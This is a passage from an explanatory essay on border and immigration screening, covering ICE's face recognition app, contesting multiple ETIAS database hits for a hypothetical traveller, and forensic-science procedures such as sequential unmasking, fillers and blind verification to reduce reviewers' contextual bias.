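These procedures give a traveller months to respond, but an immigration officer with a phone can act on a hit within minutes. DHS introduced the face recognition app Mobile Fortify in spring 2025, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers photograph someone's face, and the app searches several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that federal agents used the app throughout a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota in 2026.

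In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had called a match by the app a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He added that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. Just Futures Law (2026) repeats the claim in Thompson's words in a guide for people whom officers might scan, so the guide is not independent evidence of how ICE treats matches.

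If ICE does follow this policy, its approach differs from that of CBP, which developed the app. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, pointed out in a letter with other groups that CBP does not treat face recognition as definitive and checks federal identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The groups knew of no other American law enforcement agency with a policy of treating such matches as final.

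There is also direct evidence that the app makes mistakes. A CBP official testified that it gave two different names, both wrong, for one woman whom officers had detained in Oregon in 2025 (404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*). One case cannot establish an error rate, but it shows why an officer should want to see a birth certificate. Even a correct match may bring up an outdated immigration record.

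People cannot refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. DHS keeps photographs that match nothing in its existing data for the same period, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

Records also move between agencies. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court documents from Maine show how ICE's data on the subjects of its cases can feed CBP's border screening. One encounter with ICE could then affect how a border officer sees the same person later. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to let other police forces, potentially more than a thousand,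 use a face recognition app to check immigration status.

A police force in the EU could not lawfully treat a match as final unless a law authorised fully automated decisions and gave people at least the right to have a person intervene. An officer who looks at the screen and makes the arrest is technically a human in the process, so the argument about meaningful review applies to arrests as well as visa decisions.

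### Contesting several hits at once

If Portugal refused João, he could appeal there under Portuguese law. He could also ask the ETIAS Central Unit or the Portuguese national unit to correct his ETIAS file, and the unit he asked would have to answer within 30 days. But the faults behind his hits are in other databases, and each hit needs a different kind of correction.

| Hit | Who could put it right | What João would need to show |
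|---|---|---|
| Stolen passport | The Brazilian authority that reported the number to Interpol | A clerk entered the wrong number |
| Refusal at Lisbon airport | The Portuguese border authority | He was refused because of the passport report, which was wrong |
| Match with the smuggler | The ETIAS national unit | He is a different João Silva |

The right to correct inaccurate data is hard to apply to the second and third hits. The refusal record is accurate, so João would have to ask for an added explanation of its cause. The Europol record may also be accurate, but it is about someone else, and João has no right to see a stranger's police file. He could offer his full date of birth, his parents' names or his fingerprints, but he wouldn't know which of these Europol could compare.

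João would first have to find out that there were three hits. Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that a refusal based on a database match should name the database and, where the rules allow it, the country that entered the record. João would also need the date of each record and the reason for it, so that he could link the recorded refusal to the passport report. A list of the searches that found nothing would help him show how little of the evidence pointed to danger. He would also need the reviewer's reasoning, to see whether the reviewer counted the passport report and the recorded refusal separately.

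In the passenger-data case, the CJEU held that the person and the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind a decision, except where state security is at stake. Karaiskou and Vavoula want courts to interpret that exception narrowly, because ETIAS is mainly a tool for managing borders. If João could not see the Europol record, a judge who could see it might still check whether it described him and whether it depended on either of the other hits.

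Disproving one hit may not be enough, because the other two could still support the refusal. If João has a 70% chance of winning each challenge and the outcomes are independent, his chance of winning all three is about 34%. If he can show that the passport report caused the refusal recorded as another hit, one successful challenge removes both, and his chance of clearing all three hits rises to 49%.

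Karaiskou and Vavoula report that between September 2011 and December 2015, foreigners made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the Visa Information System, and even fewer to correct or delete it. The system was still expanding at the time, but they also suspect that applicants did not know their rights, could not find a specialist lawyer or feared that complaining would harm their next application. João would have to start with the Brazilian authorities, because Portugal has little reason to add anything to the record of his refusal until Brazil withdraws the passport report.

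## Review procedures that limit the bias

João would have much less to appeal against if an official had noticed, before anyone judged him, that his refusal at Lisbon airport resulted from the passport report. Several procedures could help officials notice such links or stop one hit from influencing how they see the next. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from forensic science, and border agencies would have to find out whether they also work in screening.

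### Before the reviewer opens the file

In source tracing, an official who will not decide the case looks up the original record behind each hit and notes who created it, when and why, and whether it relies on another record. The official then merges hits that share a source into one entry. In João's case, the reason code and date of the refusal should show that it depended on the passport report, so his reviewer would see two entries instead of three.

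The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1028* (2021) requires the ETIAS software to prepare a small file with the applicant's name, birth details and passport number. Staff can use this file to retrieve the record behind a hit from an EU or national database. But none of the functions in the decision compares the origins of two records, so staff would have to do that themselves.

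The same official could also add to the file the searches that found nothing, the age of each record, and how often hits of that kind have proved correct. In Germany, for example, staff confirmed about 41% of passenger hits in 2025. That rate helps a reviewer estimate risk, but it shouldn't influence their judgement of whether two records look alike, so they should see it only after comparing the records.

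If tracing took half an hour per file, an agency with the 10,049 hits in the earlier example would need about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time staff for a year. The agency could save time by tracing only files with several hits and files that a reviewer wants to refuse. It would then miss some record errors, but few of those that lead to a refusal.

Source tracing and merging have not been tested for whether they improve reviewers' decisions. The best evidence for them is indirect and comes from Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, in which participants did much better when the researchers pointed out that the signals overlapped. A merged entry should keep anything the officer in Lisbon noticed independently, such as a forged stamp.

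### How Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded works

Sequential unmasking controls what an examiner knows at each stage of a judgement. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published the best-known version, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E), in 2021. An earlier version was for comparisons of things like fingerprints and handwriting, but LSU-E is meant for any expert decision. For a border agency, it could work like this:

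1. The agency defines the question, such as "Is João the man in the Europol file?"
2. A case manager, who does not answer the question, lists the available information and rates each item.
3. The case manager removes irrelevant information and puts the rest in order.
4. The examiner studies the evidence itself first and records what it shows.
5. The examiner receives the other items one at a time and records any change of opinion, with the reason.

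The ratings cover how essential the information is to the question (relevance), how little room it leaves for different interpretations (objectivity), and how strongly it could push the examiner towards one answer (biasing power). The examiner should start with information that is relevant, objective and unlikely to bias them.

*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet to help laboratories do this, with a scale from 1 to 5. The worksheet reverses two of the qualities so that a low number is always better. The table shows some of the paper's suggested ratings for fingerprint work, with the closest equivalents in João's case.

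| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Equivalent for João |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | Identifying details in the Europol file |
| Suspect's print, shown alone | 4 | 4 | 1 | João's application |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 | How often name matches prove correct |
| Ranking by the search software | 4 | 4 | 3 | A match score |
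| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | The ETIAS Central Unit's check |
| Suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | João's job and home town |
| Other evidence in the case | 5 | 3 | 5 | The passport report and the refusal |

Fingerprint examiners need to see the suspect's print, but it can bias them, so they should study the print from the crime scene first. An examiner who starts with the suspect's print may begin to find its features in a blurred print from the scene. For the same reason, Otgaar and colleagues advise handwriting experts to study the disputed document before they see the suspect's handwriting.

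João's examiner would therefore begin with the Europol file and write down that its only identifying details are a common name and a year of birth. Writing this down first would make it harder for the examiner to treat João's application as a convincing match.

The ratings are also judgements. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could set a cut-off rating above which information never reaches the examiner, but they do not propose one because cases and disciplines differ too much. They also published the worksheet without testing whether it reduces errors.

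FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon, had left a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings, but the print was not his. A database search had found his print because it was similar, and the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone. They knew he was on an FBI watchlist, and the colleagues who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on analysing the evidence first, partly because an official review had criticised its circular reasoning.

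### A trial in which the order made little difference

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested the central idea of LSU-E on 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. Participants read about a man convicted of raping a colleague and scored him on a short version of an established risk scale. The researchers then told everyone the correct result, a below-average risk. Finally, participants said whether their own assessment would be the same, lower or higher.

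Either before or after using the scale, some participants also read alarming details that it does not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

| When participants read the alarming details | Share who departed from the scale's result | Share among those who had used the scale correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48% | 41% |
| After using the scale | 72% | 76% |
| Before using the scale | 76% | 82% |

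In every group, about 95% of those who departed from the result rated the risk higher. Hiding the details had a large effect, while delaying them had little or none.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant details rather than show them later. They also pointed out that real experts are never told the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025) that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which information to use, and probably often use irrelevant details. They had given participants the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point. They agreed that other parts of LSU-E, including the record of changed opinions, still needed testing, preferably with experts.

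Participants may also have reasonably disagreed about what was irrelevant. The scale doesn't include lack of empathy, but a participant could believe that it makes another crime more likely. The researchers also never asked participants to write down their own assessment before reading the details, which LSU-E would require.

The trial suggests that leaving the hit about João's possible membership in a smuggling ring until last may not reduce its influence on the reviewer's final decision. The order could still protect the identity comparison if somebody completes and records it before learning about the passport.

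### Hidden scores, shuffled lists and fillers

When software returns a ranked list of candidates, an examiner can start to favour whoever is at the top. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that someone else run the search, remove the scores and shuffle the list. The examiner judges the candidates in random order and records a decision before seeing the scores and ranks. An examiner who then changes the decision must explain why.

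Examiners in Dror and Wertheim's experiments spent longer on the print at the top of the list, even when its position was random. Shuffling therefore doesn't equalise attention across candidates, but it stops the extra attention from going systematically to the one the software ranked first. No one has tested how much this reduces mistakes in real cases.

Hiding the scores permanently could make examiners less accurate, since people in Carragher and Hancock's experiments judged faces more accurately with a good system's answers than without them. A good system's score is evidence, so the examiner should eventually use it. Hiding it at first mainly gives the agency a human judgement that does not depend on the software. Permanently hiding facts such as a suspect's criminal past would do less harm, so they can stay hidden throughout a comparison of faces. Stewart and Kukucka note that many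 face recognition systems display both scores and such facts.

Fillers are samples from people known to be innocent, shown to the examiner alongside the suspect's. They work like the other people in a police line-up. Without fillers, an examiner who expects a match has only the suspect's sample to choose. With five fillers, an examiner who guesses will pick a filler five times out of six, and the laboratory will know it is a mistake.

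*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments with fillers. In the first, fillers neutralised the effect of background information on novices comparing fingerprints. The second showed that fillers could also help if laboratories used them only when a second person checks a result, which would require far fewer fillers.

Fillers have a drawback, however. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners compared prints with or without fillers. Those given fillers made fewer correct identifications and more often found the comparison inconclusive. An inconclusive result may be acceptable if it leads to another check, but it is dangerous if it ends the search for a real suspect.

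Fillers could be especially useful for common names, though nobody seems to have tried them in border checks. An agency could mix João's application with those of five invented men with the same name and year of birth. An examiner who couldn't tell which of the six was in the Europol file would see how little the match proved.

### After the first decision

In blind verification, a second person judges the same material without knowing the first person's conclusion. When 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints, they made six false identifications. Other examiners who judged the same pairs independently caught all six, as well as most of the matches their colleagues had missed.

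If only proposed refusals go to a second reviewer, that reviewer can infer the first reviewer's decision on every file. To keep the second reviewer blind, the agency would need to mix in some files that the first reviewer wanted to approve. Including equal numbers of both would double the number of files to verify. The second reviewer should also receive the information in the same careful order as the first, because an alarming hit could otherwise mislead both.

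Two reviewers might disagree even if neither is biased. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which fingerprint experts reached a different conclusion 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again. A third reviewer could settle disagreements, or the first two could discuss them after recording their separate opinions.

A log of changed judgements records what each reviewer concluded before and after seeing each item. If an agency found that reviewers often changed "cannot tell" to "match" after reading about a stolen passport, it would have good evidence of contextual bias. Such logs are also mostly a proposal.

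ETIAS staff would have to keep such a log in national records, because the software deletes their temporary notes when they finish a case and does not let them upload the reasons for a decision to the central system. These limits reduce the risk that another country's officials will read and repeat a mistaken opinion, but they make it harder for an auditor to trace how the mistake arose.

An agency could measure reviewers' error rates by mixing invented cases with known answers into their work. Airports already test security staff similarly by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. Dror and Wertheim showed that this is possible with expert comparisons by slipping altered lists into fingerprint examiners' normal work.

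If an agency seeds 200 false hits and its reviewers confirm 20, the estimated error rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between about 7% and 15%. If one reviewer confirms 2 of 20, the estimate is also 10%, but the plausible range is about 3% to 30%. An agency can therefore detect a problem across a whole unit with far fewer seeded cases per reviewer than it needs to rank individual reviewers fairly.

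The agency should also seed correct hits, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Some of the false cases should contain record errors like João's, where the passport number is correct but the dates hint at the mistake. Reviewers would then learn about mistakes they almost never hear about in real cases. Seeded files need strict controls to keep invented suspects off other countries' watchlists.

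When a reviewer finds an error, the correction has to reach every record based on that error. The ETIAS software lets staff mark possible inaccuracies at any time, but marking one does not correct an Interpol record or add an explanation to a refusal in another database. To fix this, agencies could store a link from each record to the records and decisions based on it. Portugal would then receive an alert when Brazil corrected its record, and could add a note to the refusal and reopen any decision based on that refusal.

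Such links might have helped officials remove Rahinah Ibrahim's name from every watchlist it had been copied to. They would also show in detail which agencies hold information about a person, so agencies would need to restrict access to the links. Agencies should send corrections automatically, but an official should check what each correction changes, because a conviction or an officer's own observation may still be valid after another record proves wrong.

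### João's file under these procedures

The table shows how three officials and a second reviewer could handle João's application.

| Official | What the official sees | What the official records | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing officer | Three hits and the records behind them | Two sources and nine searches with no hit | If the officer in Lisbon had a separate reason for the refusal, it would count as new evidence |
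| Identity officer | The identifying details in the Europol file, then João's application and five fillers | "Cannot tell which, if any, is the same man" | A full date of birth in the Europol file could rule João out or strengthen the match |
| Reviewer, first stage | The passport report, with the refusal listed under it | A request to João for documents and to Brazil to check the number | If Brazil confirms the typing error, neither entry is evidence against him |
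| Reviewer, second stage | The smuggling allegation, the identity officer's finding, the nine blanks and the reliability of name matches | A risk assessment, plus the reason for any change | A separate link between João and the ring would make the allegation much more serious |
| Second reviewer | The same information in the same order, without the first decision | An independent assessment | A disagreement goes to a third reviewer |

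If Brazil replies in time, the only remaining evidence against João is one name match. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance that he is the man in the Europol file is about 0.4%. The reviewer could approve his application without deciding whether the smuggler is dangerous.

Even if Brazil does not reply, the reviewer knows that the refusal adds nothing to the passport report. João might help by showing that he has always had his passport, or by explaining what happened in Lisbon. The reviewer might still refuse him, but would have to rely on one unverified report and a weak name match rather than three apparent grounds for suspicion.

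The same steps could strengthen the case against a real smuggler. Suppose Brazil confirmed the theft, the officer in Lisbon had found a forged stamp, and the traveller's full date of birth matched the Europol file. The tracing officer would report that the hits came from separate sources, and the second reviewer would probably agree with the refusal. The procedure would have ruled out some innocent explanations that a quick count of hits would not.

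### Objections to the procedures

The most obvious objection to these procedures is that they cause delay. ETIAS reviewers work to short deadlines, and the software sorts files by the time left before the next step and warns staff about deadlines. Even if the reviewer asked João for documents, Brazil would have only about 18 days to answer. To limit the delay, an agency could reserve the full procedure for files with several hits or a likely refusal, and let one official clear obvious false hits.

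A border guard who sees an arrest alert for a violent suspect can't safely wait for three people to study the file separately. The guard could hold the traveller briefly based on the hit and leave the slower review for the decision that follows, as long as the file doesn't list the detention as another reason for suspicion.

Withholding context can also cause officials to miss a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fillers reduce the share of correct matches that reviewers confirm from 95% to 85%, and the share of false hits they confirm from 10% to 5%. With 50 dangerous and 9,999 harmless applicants, reviewers would confirm matches for five fewer dangerous people and about 500 fewer harmless ones. The agency needs to know what happens to unconfirmed cases, because giving those five dangerous applicants another check would mainly take extra time, while approving them automatically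 could lead to an attack.

Context can also be more relevant than it first appears. João's passport hit is irrelevant to whether he resembles the smuggler, unless the Europol file records that the smuggler travels on stolen Brazilian passports. The case manager has to notice that connection before deciding what to hide, so the reviewer who makes the final decision should eventually see all the relevant evidence, even if the identity officer does not. Dror likewise distinguishes people who should examine one part of a case from people whose job is to combine the parts.

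Reviewers often can't be completely blind, because a hit is the reason for the review. ETIAS, for example, sends officials only files in which something has raised a concern. The agency can still hide the other hits from each reviewer. The software lets several people in a unit work on different hits in one application and combine their findings into one opinion. But anyone with the right credentials can view a hit at any time, so the unit would have to restrict those credentials and make each person record a finding before they discuss the application. Mixing in test files with no genuine concern would also help, because staff could no longer assume that every file contains a real threat.

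Secret sources are harder to deal with. Europol may be unable to tell João's reviewer where its information came from, especially if it came from an informant. An official with the necessary clearance could examine the sources and give the reviewer only the label "same source", "separate sources" or "unknown". The reviewer would have to trust the label, and a court might need access to the underlying records to check it.

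The label "unknown" would probably be common, because two agencies can rely on the same informant without realising it. A reviewer who received that label could assess the file twice, first as if the hits were independent and then as if they were copies. The missing information would matter only if the two assessments led to different decisions, and the reviewer would then have a specific reason to ask the agencies for more before refusing anyone.
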